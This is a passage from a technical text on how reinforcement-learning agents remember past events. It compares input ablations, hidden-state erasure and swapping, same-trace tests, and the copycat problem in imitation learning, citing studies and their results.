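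The hardest tasks for a trace-only policy are those where the agent needs one of many old events and can't predict which. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes a two-step task in which some trials begin with a barcode from an earlier trial, indicating that what happened on that trial is relevant again. The most recent action and reward are of little use because they come from a different trial, and a choice between two actions can't store the outcomes of all the trials a barcode might refer to. An agent with an added episodic memory, a record of individual past trials, earned more reward than a standard meta-learning agent. Its success on the barcode trials is evidence that it used a record of old events, but that record could have been in the added memory rather than the recurrent network's hidden state.

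## What removing the action and reward inputs shows

In an *input ablation*, a researcher removes one of an agent's inputs and sees what the agent can no longer do, which can help show where it keeps its record of old events. Published ablations of the last action and last reward have sometimes had very large effects, but most of those effects would look the same whether or not the agent remembered anything from before the last step.

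### Removing an input before or after training

In a *retrained ablation*, the researcher trains a new agent without the input to test whether an agent can learn the task from the remaining inputs. In a *test-time ablation*, the researcher removes the input from an agent trained with it to test whether that agent relies on it.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose an agent in the hop-and-stride corridor keeps track of the cue only by copying its last action, and its hidden state carries nothing forward. If a researcher blanks out the last-action input during testing, the agent guesses at the junction and is right half the time. But a new agent trained without that input can learn to keep the cue in its hidden state and turn correctly every time. Someone who ran only the retrained ablation would see no drop in accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the original agent never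 used its last action.

Test-time ablation has a problem of its own, because the network still needs some value in place of the input, and zero is rarely neutral. In a bandit, a last reward of zero means that the last pull lost. Designers usually encode the last action as a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for each of the others, so the network may never have received all zeros in training. The agent might then fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks the information. A safer replacement is the last action from the same point in a randomly chosen episode. In the corridor, this would be "hop" half the time and "stride" the other half, so the input would look normal but carry no information about the cue.

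An agent retrained without the action and reward inputs never receives unfamiliar values, but its failure is also ambiguous. The remaining inputs may not contain enough information, or they may contain enough but make the task harder to learn.

### Without the last reward

Without the reward input, the agents that Wang and colleagues tested performed at chance on bandits and the two-step task. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they retrained the agents, but for two-armed bandits and the two-step task, the result follows from the rules either way. None of the agent's remaining inputs depends on which arm or second-stage state is better. Each is equally likely to be the better one, so every policy earns the same average reward, even one with a perfect memory of its own actions.

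*MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop in a navigation task. The agent has a recurrent network that learns to predict what will happen next, and a policy that chooses actions from the network's state. The agent has to find a goal in one corner of each of three rooms, in order, and then do it again with the goals in the same places. It gains 1 point at a goal and loses 0.1 on any other step. The first two goals give points only once per run, but the agent can keep collecting points at the last one. The agent averaged 156.2 points with the last reward among its inputs and 11.5 without it.

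Rimon and colleagues expected this, because the agent observes only its own position and can't tell one set of goals from another without rewards. It can still visit every corner of the first two rooms and then wait in one corner of the third, which will be the goal a quarter of the time. Waiting there earns 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175 points per step on average, which may be why the score stayed above zero.

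The second run through the rooms is better evidence of a long record than the ablation is. The agent starts again from the first room, and to go straight to all three goals it has to know which of 64 possible arrangements it is in, which takes 6 bits. Its last action, one of four moves, carries at most 2 bits, and the last reward adds little. An agent that went straight to each goal on the second run would therefore need more than the one-step trace.

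Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, removed the last-reward input from an agent that learns from recorded data. The agent uses a transformer, not a recurrent network. In Cheetah-Vel, a simulated robot has to run at a target speed that differs between tasks. Performance fell clearly without the last reward, and it also fell in a sparse version that gives reward only when the robot is close to the target speed. The paper reports these drops as learning curves, without final scores.

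In Cheetah-Vel, the reward is

$$r = -|v - v^*| - 0.05\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $v^*$ is the target and the last term is a penalty for large actions. One reward is enough to narrow the target down to two speeds. If the robot is running at 1.0 and the reward is −0.8 after adding back the penalty, the target is either 0.2 or 1.8. A second reward at a different speed settles which, provided that the agent still has some record of the first. An agent that reacts only to the last step and one that combines many steps both need the reward to find the target.

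The loss on Cheetah-Vel was larger when the agent explored a new task itself than when it received recorded experience of that task. A likely reason is that a different policy produced the recordings for each task. If a policy already runs near the target speed, its movements reveal the target even without rewards.

### Why reward ablations don't separate the readings

A bandit player that keeps counts in its hidden state needs each reward to update them. A player that follows win-stay lose-shift needs the latest reward to decide whether to stay, and a player that stores outcomes in its actions needs the reward to determine what to store. All three fail if the reward is missing for the whole episode, so the ablation confirms that rewards matter but doesn't show how long their influence lasts.

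Removing the reward partway through an episode would be more informative. Suppose the arms of a linked two-armed bandit give rewards on 90% and 10% of pulls, and the reward input stays at zero from pull 51 onward. An agent that has counted outcomes will have seen about 45 that favored the better arm and 5 that favored the other. It treats each zero as a loss, which reduces this lead of 40 by one, so it keeps choosing the better arm for roughly another 40 pulls. Win-stay lose-shift also treats each zero as a loss, but it switches arms on every pull and so chooses the better arm only half the time. Because a missing reward is treated as a loss, the test shows how much earlier evidence the agent weighs against the latest outcome.

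### What the last action adds to the hidden state

The last reward comes from the environment, so the network often can't predict it. The last action is different, because $h_{t-1}$ already determines its probability and the input adds only which action the agent sampled. The most information this can add, in bits, is the entropy of the policy:

$$H(a_{t-1}\mid h_{t-1}) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid h_{t-1})\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid h_{t-1})$$

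With two equally likely actions, the last-action input adds 1 bit. If the agent chooses one action 90% of the time, the input adds 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it adds 0.08 bits. This amount approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The input also adds less if the new observation or reward reveals the action, as when an agent can see that it has moved left.

Schlegel and colleagues used a task at one end of this range. In Ring World, an agent moves around a circle of ten positions, only one of which has a distinctive observation, and the network learns to predict when that observation will return. The agent moves clockwise or counterclockwise with equal probability, so the network's hidden state holds no information about the next move, and the action input adds a full bit at every step. Without that input, the network soon loses track of the agent's position.

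Agents usually become more predictable as they learn to earn rewards. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues used an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that favors varied choices, and gradually reduced its weight from 1 to 0. In their two-armed tasks, the action input probably added close to a full bit of information per pull early in training and probably much less late in training, at least once one arm was clearly ahead.

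This makes it hard to interpret a retrained ablation of the action input. If the policy becomes nearly deterministic, an agent without the input can in principle infer its last action from its hidden state. It may then perform as well as an agent with the input, even if the latter relies on the action loop. A network can use an input even when the same information is available elsewhere. In the hop-and-stride corridor, for example, an agent that never makes a copying error has the cue in both its hidden state and its action input when it chooses to hop. The next hop may depend on either or both.

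The last-action input can also help when the final policy is deterministic. Without it, the network has to work out its previous action from the hidden state, which uses some of its capacity and may be difficult to learn. Many algorithms add random actions during training, and some train the network on *replayed* experience, meaning stored steps from earlier versions of the agent. The current network's hidden state shows what the current policy would do, which may differ from what an older version did, so the action input can supply information in training that it wouldn't add later.

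### Two mazes with opposite results

In experiments first published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, Schlegel and colleagues tested the action input in two mazes, using both simple recurrent networks and *GRUs*. A GRU is a recurrent network that learns how much of its hidden state to keep and how much to replace at each step.

In Bakker's maze, the best network was a GRU without the action input. Schlegel and colleagues attribute this to what the task requires. The cue means the same thing whatever the agent does afterward, moving north or south has no effect until the junction, and the agent doesn't need to know how far along the corridor it is. Because the agents explored at random, the action input added up to about half a bit of information per step, but this information was of almost no use.

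The next experiment used the *Directional T-maze*, in which the agent faces a particular direction. It can move forward, turn clockwise or turn counterclockwise, and it sees only what is in front of it. At the start, the wall on the goal's side has a distinctive marking, the same one whether the goal is north or south. All other walls look the same, and so do all views without a wall.

Suppose the agent is facing east, turns once, and sees a wall with the marking. The goal is to the south if the agent turned clockwise and to the north if it turned counterclockwise. The observations are identical in both cases, so locating the goal requires information about which way the agent turned. An agent without the action input could avoid this problem by always turning clockwise first, so that its hidden state would determine the goal's direction.

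Random exploration defeats this plan. With three actions and a 10% chance of acting at random, the agent takes an action it didn't intend on 6.7% of steps. Over ten steps along the corridor, it makes at least one unintended turn about half the time. When a wall appears in front of it, it can infer that it turned but not which way. If it corrects in the wrong direction, it faces back along the corridor, which looks the same as the view ahead. The action input adds at most 0.42 bits per step here, slightly less than in Bakker's maze, but the agent needs that information to stay oriented.

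In the main experiment, networks without the action input failed to learn this maze in 300,000 steps. But so did networks that received the action in the usual way. Schlegel and colleagues compared two ways of including it, which for a simple recurrent network are

$$h_t = \sigma\big(W x_t + V a_{t-1} + b\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_t = \sigma\big(W_{a_{t-1}}\, x_t\big).$$

Here $x_t$ combines the observation with the previous hidden state, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The additive version, on the left, adds a contribution from the last action. The multiplicative version, on the right, has a separate set of weights for each action. Only networks with multiplicative updates did well. How the network should update its record of direction depends on the turn, since facing east becomes facing south after a clockwise turn and north after a counterclockwise one. Separate weights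 can represent these updates directly. In Bakker's maze, the same design is wasteful because the network has to learn nearly the same update once for every action.

The additive version and the version with no action input both failed, so comparing only those two could have led a researcher to conclude that the input made no difference. In a further experiment, Schlegel and colleagues used larger networks and trained them on the agent's latest steps instead of replayed experience. A GRU with an additive action input then reached reasonable performance, while no network without the action input had a good run. This is stronger evidence that the missing information was the problem for agents that keep exploring, but it doesn't show that a fully deterministic agent would need the input.

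The results from neither maze are evidence that an agent stored an old event in its actions. In the Directional T-maze, the action input helps the agent interpret what it sees and track which way it is facing. The agent still has to remember which side the goal is on as it moves along the corridor, and if it walks straight ahead, its last action is "forward" whichever side that is. Removing the action input therefore has a large effect even in a task where the agent has to hold most of what it remembers in its hidden state.

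### Comparisons across other tasks

Ni and colleagues trained recurrent agents with different combinations of inputs on several families of tasks. In each of three meta-learning tasks, the best combination matched what the agent had to find out and also included a termination flag.

| Task | What the agent has to find out | What reveals it | Last action | Last reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Circle | Position of a goal | A reward near the goal | no | yes |
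| Wind | A constant push on every move | The gap between intended and actual movement | yes | no |
| Cheetah-Vel | Target speed | The reward, after allowing for the penalty on large actions | yes | yes |

In Semi-Circle, the agent observes its position, which already shows how it moved. In Wind, the goal stays in the same place across tasks, so the weights can learn where it is and the reward has nothing to add. The agent can calculate the push by subtracting its last action from its change in position:

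$$\text{wind} = s_{t} - s_{t-1} - a_{t-1}$$

This uses the previous position as well as the last action, so the one-step trace isn't generally enough on its own. These results come from the best of many variants, each trained only four times, so small differences between variants could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the rules of the tasks.

Ni and colleagues say that adding inputs such as the last reward can increase an agent's total reward by up to 30%. Their clearest example is Walker-P, in which a simulated robot has to walk while receiving its joint positions and angles but not its velocities. Adding the last reward to an agent that already received its last action raised the average total reward from 981.6 to 1,345.0, a 37% gain. However, they chose this task because the change helped most there, and the four runs without the last reward had a standard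 deviation of 339, nearly as large as the gain.

If the gain is real, it probably has little to do with old events. Ni and colleagues suggest that the reward helps reveal how fast the robot's body is moving. An agent could also estimate this by comparing its current position with the previous one, if it remembered that position. If so, the last reward would substitute for a missing speed sensor and reduce the need for even one step of memory. An agent with no hidden state could benefit too.

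The last reward also helped in other tasks with hidden velocities, but the best agent on average across all eight tasks in that family received only the observation and last action. In two other families, where robots differed in density and friction, the best agents received only observations. The last action should help reveal such differences, much as it does in Wind, so an informative input doesn't always improve learning.

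Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, removed the previous action and the longer history separately. Their agent decides whether to act immediately, using a fast policy, or to spend time planning several moves ahead. It has no hidden state. Instead, it receives three values for each of its last four decisions: a measure of the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice. The table gives the average time per episode, including planning time, so lower is better.

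| Task | All inputs | No previous choice | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 24.3 | 36.3 | 110.7 |
| DoorKey | 25.1 | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| Fetch | 12.2 | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| Navigation | 39.6 | 37.9 | 40.7 |

Without the history, the agent has only its current observation and last action, much like a trace-only policy without the reward. In DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal, these inputs were almost enough, and removing the last action hurt performance more than removing the history did. In Box Push, where a bad move can make the task impossible, removing the history hurt performance far more than removing the last action did. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the agent could no longer tell whether it was making progress. The same design gave opposite results in the two tasks, so how much the last action helps in one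 task is a poor guide to how much it helps in another.

### What each result would allow a researcher to conclude

Using both kinds of ablation is more informative than using either alone. If performance collapses when a researcher removes the action input from a trained agent, but a new agent trained without the input does just as well as the original, then the original relied on an input that the task doesn't require. Storage in the action loop would produce this pattern. So would a bandit player that keeps counts in its hidden state and uses the action input to credit each reward to the right arm, because a retrained player could learn to work out its own last choice. If two actions are interchangeable, giving them the same input code could help distinguish these explanations.

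| Input removed | When | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Before training or at test time | Falls to chance | The agent has no other useful evidence about the task. Its record of past rewards could be long or one step deep. |
| Reward | Before training | Little change | Other inputs supply what the agent needs. |
| Action | Before training | Falls | The input supplies needed information or makes learning easier. The agent may use it to interpret observations and rewards, not to store old events. |
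| Action | Before training | Little change | An agent can learn the task without the action loop. An agent that has the input may still use the loop. |
| Action | At test time | Falls | This agent uses the input, provided that the replacement values were realistic. |
| Action | At test time | Little change | This agent doesn't need the action loop. Old information can still reach it through its hidden state, its last reward or its surroundings. |
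| Action | Both, separately | Falls only at test time | This agent uses the input for something that other agents can do without it, which may or may not be storage. |

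## What removing recurrence or altering the trace shows

One control removes an agent's hidden state but keeps the last action and last reward as inputs. If the agent then fails where a recurrent agent succeeds, the current observation and those two inputs were probably not enough. The opposite control, which removes the last action or reward from the inputs, doesn't reveal what the hidden state was carrying.

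### Training an agent without a hidden state

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports this control on a task about cause and effect. Each episode has a new network of five quantities, called nodes. A change in one node can raise another, lower it or leave it alone, and the agent can observe four of the five. In one version, at each of the first four steps, the agent sets a node of its choice to 5 and observes the values of the others. The environment then sets one node to −5 and indicates which one. The agent picks a node and receives that node's value as its reward.

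Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one of the four visible nodes is worth −5 and the others average zero. An agent needs only the current observation to avoid the −5 node, which raises its average to about zero. To earn more, it has to predict how the −5 node will affect the others. That usually takes the results of several experiments, but only the latest result is still among its inputs when it makes the final choice.

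The main agents had an LSTM and received the observation, last action and last reward. The control received the same inputs but had no LSTM. It earned 0.080 ± 2.077, about the reward gained by avoiding the −5 node. The ± value isn't defined, but it is about the right size for the spread of rewards between episodes. One LSTM agent, by contrast, earned more than a player could by knowing every correlation in the network but not what caused what.

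This gap supports recall in the LSTM agents, but the control is too weak a baseline. The control also learned by a different algorithm, so the missing LSTM was not the only difference. In the version with experiments, a trace-only policy could do better than the control by always experimenting on the visible node that comes first in the network. A quarter of the time, the environment will set that same node to −5. Every effect then reverses, so the node that fell furthest in the experiment will now rise the most. Based on the task's rules, this strategy would average about 1.1 points over all possible networks, compared with 2.3 for a player who knows the whole network. A score therefore has to be well above 1.1, not just above 0.08, to be strong evidence of recall.

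Other agents in the same study provide evidence that doesn't depend on this bar. They could only observe the network, and they earned more when they could observe it for four times as long. A policy that uses only the latest observation gains nothing from a longer episode. The environment ignored these agents' actions until the final choice, so they could have used them to store information, but an action chosen from eight options holds at most 3 bits.

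A robot task in *MemBodied* (2026) allows a similar comparison. The robot has to swap two identical blocks in three moves, using an empty pad, and then press a button. The camera image doesn't show how many moves it has made, because a layout from the middle of the task can also be a starting layout. A policy without memory pressed the button too early in 41 of 50 runs, and one with recurrent memory did so in 19. The recurrent policy still tracked its progress unreliably, pressing the button after only two moves in 12 of its 22 failures.

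### Erasing the hidden state of a trained agent

To find out what an existing agent relies on, a researcher has to interfere with that agent's own hidden state.

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reach a ball with simulated robot arms. Each agent had an LSTM and received a camera image, and some also received readings from the arm's joints. None received its last action or reward. For half of the agents, the colors and textures of everything except the ball changed at random throughout training. Dai and colleagues then held the LSTM's state constant and measured how often the trained agents still reached the ball.

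Each part of the hidden state was set to its average value during normal operation instead of zero. A hidden state of zeros can be as unusual for the network as a blanked-out input. The network might also have learned to use its state as a constant offset that carries no information. Such an agent could fail with zeros but would still work with the averages.

The table gives success rates before and after this change, all under the simulator's standard colors.

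| Robot | Joint readings | Trained with fixed colors | Trained with random colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | 1.000 → 0.988 | 0.983 → 0.658 |
| Fetch | yes | 1.000 → 0.990 | 0.997 → 0.838 |
| Jaco | no | 0.995 → 0.919 | 0.650 → 0.422 |
| Jaco | yes | 0.995 → 0.943 | 0.991 → 0.746 |

The agents trained with fixed colors had an LSTM and solved the task, but they hardly used their changing hidden state. Having a recurrent network is therefore not evidence of recall. The agents trained with random colors did depend on their changing hidden state, but perhaps only for information a few steps old. They may have learned to combine several images because a single one was unreliable. As Dai and colleagues note, a drop in performance shows that the agent uses its recurrence, but does not show what the agent uses it for.

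An average can also be a value that never occurs in normal operation. For example, if one number in the hidden state is 1 after a north cue and −1 after a south cue, its average is 0.

Erasing a state can also lower an agent's performance more than having one raises it. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer agent that receives its last action and reward, as in RL², and can look back over at most 32 steps. After every 32 steps, it writes a new summary from the old summary and those steps, then discards the steps. The summary is a kind of hidden state that changes only at the end of each 32-step block.

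In one task, the agent receives 104 cards from four categories and must state at every step how many of a given category it has received. The normal agent was right 98.9% of the time, and an agent trained without the summary was right 68.0% of the time. When Wang, Xue and colleagues erased the normal agent's summary at every boundary, it did considerably worse than the agent trained without one, because it had learned to rely on the summary and had not learned to make full use of the last 32 steps.

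Another experiment used a version of Bakker's maze with a corridor of 128 cells. The agent had only enough steps to walk to the junction and turn, so it had none left for an action that records the cue. With the summary, it always turned correctly. An agent trained without the summary couldn't use the action loop to replace the missing state. It turned the same way in every run and was right 51.4% of the time.

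### Pushing an agent to the opposite wall

A researcher can alter whatever may be carrying the information instead of removing part of the network. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) does this in a maze with a wide corridor. A grass tile at the start means that the reward is at the left end of the junction, and a sand tile means that it is at the right end. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue soon drops out of view.

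Déletang and colleagues compared an agent that had an LSTM with one that had no internal memory. Both reached the correct end almost every time. Both kept to the side of the corridor where the reward would be, so their position could have carried the cue. After three steps, the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. They estimated the probabilities below from 1,000 simulated runs for each case.

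| Cue | Push | LSTM agent correct | Memoryless agent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | none | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand | none | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass | to the right wall | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand | to the left wall | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The estimates start from a flat prior, so they are never exactly 0 or 1. The values 0.996 and 0.004 may therefore represent no failures and no successes, respectively.

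The memoryless agent went to the wrong end almost every time, so its scores were far below one half. If the push had merely confused it, it would still have reached the correct end about half the time. Its errors are what one would expect if it used the nearest wall to decide which way to turn.

Before the push, the LSTM agent had two records of the cue, one in its hidden state and one in its position. After the push, the two no longer matched, and the agent followed its hidden state. Erasing the hidden state instead might have affected the agent's behavior little, because it could have followed the wall. When an agent may have two carriers of a past event, making them conflict shows which one it follows.

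The push changed the agent's position, not a last-action input. The paper describes the agents as receiving only the observation from outside at each step, so neither could use the action loop.

### Applying the same test to the last action

Three comparable tests can be run on an agent that receives the one-step trace. The first, the same-trace test, varies the agent's history but not its current inputs. The second changes only the last action that the agent receives as input. The third swaps the hidden states of two runs that began with different cues, without changing either run's current inputs.

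The table gives the predictions of the three readings for an agent whose behavior depends on an earlier cue, or appears to.

| Test | The hidden state remembers | The last inputs do the work | The action loop is the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different histories, same current inputs | The choice differs | The choice is the same | The choice is the same |
| Different last action reported | The choice still fits the original cue | The next choice may change, but only as a reaction to the last step | The choice fits the cue that the new action stands for |
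| Hidden states exchanged | The choice fits the other run's cue | No change | No change |

The second and third readings make the same predictions in two of the tests because both describe a trace-only policy. Their predictions can differ in the remaining test. After a north cue in the hop-and-stride corridor, a researcher could change "hop" to "stride" in the trace when the agent is halfway along. If the action loop carries the cue, the agent will stride for the rest of the corridor and then turn south. If the last action had only a passing influence, the agent will soon go back to hopping.

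### A single loss after ten wins

Suppose an agent playing a two-armed bandit with independent arms has won ten pulls of arm A, lost the eleventh, and never tried arm B. The expected reward is now 0.85 for A and 0.50 for B. In a second history, the agent lost all eleven pulls of A, so A's expected reward is 0.08. The trace is the same after both histories because both end with a loss on A. An agent that keeps counts stays with A after the first history and switches to B after the second, whereas win-stay lose-shift switches to B after both.

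If the researcher takes the first history but reports the last action as B instead of A, the counting agent records ten wins for A and one loss for B. Their values become 0.92 and 0.33, so it still chooses A. Win-stay lose-shift would have switched to B with the correct report, but it now attributes the loss to B and switches to A.

In the third test, the agent wins ten times. Just before the network receives the loss, the researcher replaces its hidden state with one from the run of ten losses. The counting agent adds an eleventh loss and switches to B. A win-stay lose-shift agent also chooses B, but it would have done so without the replacement.

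The second test is the least decisive here because both agents choose A after the change, so we can tell them apart only by comparing these choices with their original ones. The other two tests are more direct because they change only what the agent could know from earlier pulls.

### What follows from a difference, and from no difference

The same-trace test can establish recall because, with fixed weights, the agent's action probabilities depend only on its previous hidden state and its current inputs. If two histories end in the same observation $o$, last action $a$ and last reward $r$, only the hidden states $h$ and $h'$ can differ:

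$$\pi\big(g(h,o,a,r)\big) \neq \pi\big(g(h',o,a,r)\big) \;\Longrightarrow\; h \neq h'$$

Any effect of the older event on the choice must therefore pass through the hidden state. If the agent has other inputs, such as a clock or a termination flag, those must match too. The researcher should also compare the agent's action probabilities instead of single choices, which can differ by chance.

If an agent acts differently after two histories that share only their last step, it may still remember only the step before that, so the difference doesn't show how long its memory lasts. To find out, the researcher can change one event at a time, moving further back with each test, much as Akam and colleagues measured the influence of each earlier trial.

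Two different hidden states can lead to the same choice, so matching choices don't show that the states are the same. For example, arm A has an estimated value of 0.85 after ten wins and a loss, and 0.69 after eight wins and three losses. An agent that keeps exact counts would choose A in both cases, so comparing a single choice wouldn't reveal the counts, which might affect its behavior only several losses later. To rule out recall, a researcher therefore has to compare histories that call for different choices and check more than one point in the run.

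An agent may also store the cue in its hidden state but follow its last action when the two conflict. A decoder would then find the cue, but a same-trace test might still show no effect.

Natural runs may not include the necessary pairs, in which the cues differ but the last action is the same. For example, no such pair will occur if an agent always hops after a north cue and strides after a south cue. Their absence suggests that the last-action input could be carrying the cue, but the researcher has to create the pairs by forcing an action.

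### Unfamiliar combinations

Forcing a mismatch can produce inputs that the network never received in training. If an agent has always hopped after a north cue, its network has never received "stride" as the last action while its hidden state reflected a north cue. The network may respond erratically to this combination, and the researcher could mistake this for dependence on the altered input.

One precaution is to make the agent actually take the reported action, so that its position and reward are consistent with that action. Agents that sample their actions, or that explored at random in training, will have taken such unintended actions before. Another precaution is to swap hidden states between two runs with the same cue. If the agent still behaves normally, the swap itself does little harm.

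How the agent's turn changes is better evidence than whether it changes. A confused agent would turn north or south roughly at random. If the agent consistently turns toward the cue from the other run, confusion is a poor explanation, as it was for the memoryless agent that followed the wrong wall.

Erasing the agent's state removes information, while exchanging it for another supplies specific wrong information. If the agent uses the information in its state, the exchange should lead it to particular wrong answers.

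### Tests from 2026

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran a test similar to the same-trace test on robot policies that keep past observations in a memory bank instead of relying only on a recurrent hidden state. A robot picks up a block from one of several trays and later has to return it to the same one. They created pairs of histories with different original trays but the same current inputs, including the image, the robot's recent actions and its clocks. They used the same random seed for both histories in a pair, so chance could not produce a difference.

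Changing the history changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs. But the action favored the correct tray only 72.9% of the time, and it was right for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. The same policy had completed all 20 ordinary runs of the task in an earlier check. Many of its errors involved one tray, for which it was right 11.5% of the time.

In a second task, where the robot had to exchange two blocks, the action again changed in all 24 pairs, but the robot headed for the same tray after both histories and so was right half the time. An agent can therefore pass a same-trace test that looks only for some difference in behavior without using its memory to make the choice the task requires. For a bandit player, the equivalent would be a slight change in the probability of choosing A when the history calls for B.

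Zhang, Xiang and Chen also replaced the stored history during ordinary runs of the tray task. When the replacement was a reconstruction of the policy's own history, one policy succeeded in all 48 runs and the other in 47. When it came from a run with a different tray, both policies committed to that tray in all 48 runs and never completed the task. Disruption from the replacement itself is unlikely to explain these failures, because the policies almost always succeeded with their own reconstructed histories.

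The effect was harder to detect on a physical robot. Changing the random seed altered the robot's planned joint positions by 0.067 radians, while changing its memory altered them by only 0.008. If the seeds are not matched, a same-trace test on such a robot could easily miss a real effect or mistake noise for one.

Li and colleagues copied a recurrent hidden state from one run into another. Their agent used a GRU and had to find a goal in a maze, seeing only the cells around it. It didn't receive its last action or reward as input. The agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route when it started with an empty state, and about 50 when it started with the state from a run that had already settled.

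The researchers then randomized different parts of the transplanted state. The agent kept its advantage when they randomized everything except the few directions that best matched its route, but lost it when they randomized only those directions. Because the agent didn't receive its last action as input, this is strong evidence that its hidden state could carry a route. It can't show whether an agent that did receive its last action would depend on its hidden state as much.

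Similar swaps work for memory outside the network. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes language-model agents that save notes in files and read them later. With everything else unchanged, including the state of the task, erasing the notes partway through a task reduced the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and replacing them with notes from a different task reduced it by 11.5.

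The summary agent of Wang, Xue and colleagues is closer to RL² because it receives the last action and reward. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, which stay in the same places between attempts. At one boundary, the researchers replaced its summary with one from a run in a different room. The agent had just discarded its recent steps, so its next choice could depend only on the summary and the current inputs.

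After its summary was exchanged for one from another room, the agent went to that room's key position first on its next attempt far more often than it did with its own summary or an erased one. It also opened fewer doors over the rest of the run than an agent with an erased summary. The last action and reward were still accurate at the time of the exchange, so they can't explain why the agent went to the other room's key position.

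In the card-counting task, the same exchange made the agent give the counts implied by the other run's summary. After the agent next rewrote its summary, its answers moved partway back toward the correct counts. The early cards never reappeared, so the agent's only new evidence about them was whether its answers earned a reward. It received that evidence through its last-reward input and could carry it forward in the next summary.

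## Whether training leads agents to rely on their last action

An agent in the hop-and-stride corridor can carry the cue in its hidden state, in its actions or in both, and each earns about the same reward. Which one it uses therefore depends on which is easier to learn. There is a simple argument that the last action should be easier, and policies trained by imitation often rely on it too much. There is much less evidence that agents trained on reward do the same.

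### A shorter path for learning

Most recurrent agents learn by *backpropagation through time*, the kind of backward calculation that weakened over long gaps in the networks of Lin and colleagues. To connect a choice at step $t$ with an event at step $k$ through the hidden state, it multiplies one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial h_{t-2}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}$$

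If each factor shrinks the signal by 10%, about half a percent is left after 50 steps. Designers also often *truncate* the calculation after a fixed number of steps to save time. The hidden state can still carry information forward from before the cutoff, but training gives the network no direct credit for storing it.

The last action enters the network at step $t$ itself, so none of these factors apply. Even with a cutoff of one step, a network can learn to hop whenever its last action was a hop.

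Long delays do make memory hard to learn in practice. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies to remember a few bits and report one of them later. With two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 runs stored enough information. In a robot task with camera images, none of eight runs did so under ordinary training, but six of eight did when the memory was also trained to predict the expert's future behavior. The networks therefore had room for the information but had difficulty learning to keep it.

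The same study shows that policies can use an easier route instead of memory. In a task where a robot had to remember where to place an object, the researchers leaked the answer into its observations, and success rose from 59% to 96%. With the two smaller leaks, 11 of 15 policies and 8 of 14 placed the object correctly even though their memory held too little information to do so. This happened in none of the 166 correct runs without a leak. With a larger leak, it happened in only 4 of 16, so the effect does not steadily increase with the size of the leak.

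### Two gaps in the argument

The argument assumes that the network has to learn to store the event, but a random network may store it already. Wang, He and Jin tested their frozen networks on a task with a one-bit cue. A frozen GRU and a fully trained one both still answered correctly every time after 128 steps. A frozen linear recurrent network managed 256 steps, and a trained one managed 512. The agents with frozen networks only had to learn to read the cue from the current hidden state, which is also a one-step path. This may not hold for more complicated records. The paper cites earlier work in which agents with frozen networks failed at counting tasks, and counting is also necessary for playing a bandit.

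The other gap is that storing a cue in the action loop takes more than responding to the last action. The agent has to choose its first action according to the cue, repeat that action until it reaches the junction, and then turn according to it. Each of these habits is useless without the others. The reward at the junction can reinforce an early action in this sequence without any backpropagation through the network, but only if the last action still depends on the cue when the agent gets there.

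Even if the first action matches the cue perfectly, each copy with error rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies the correlation between action and cue by $1-2\varepsilon$. An untrained agent that hops and strides at random has $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$, so the correlation falls to zero after one copy. If the agent repeats its last action 60% of the time, the correlation after ten copies is about $10^{-7}$. If it does so 90% of the time, the correlation is about 0.11. The action loop is therefore hard to discover over a long delay unless the agent already repeats itself for another reason.

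### Copying the demonstrator's last action

Imitation learning can train agents to rely on their last action. In its simplest form, *behavioral cloning*, a network learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what an expert will do next. Experts often repeat the same action for many steps, so their last action predicts the next one very well.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem* and illustrate it with a car at a traffic light. Suppose the expert brakes for 100 frames while the light is red and then drives for 100 frames. A policy that copies the expert's last action is right on 198 of the 199 frames that have a predecessor, and it would also score well on unseen demonstrations. But when the policy controls the car, it copies its own last action, so it starts by braking and keeps braking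 after the light turns green.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, had already produced this failure by giving policies their last action as an input. They used a simulated car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. In the games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the last action. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those with the last action nevertheless needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved prediction on held-out data and lowered the score in actual play.

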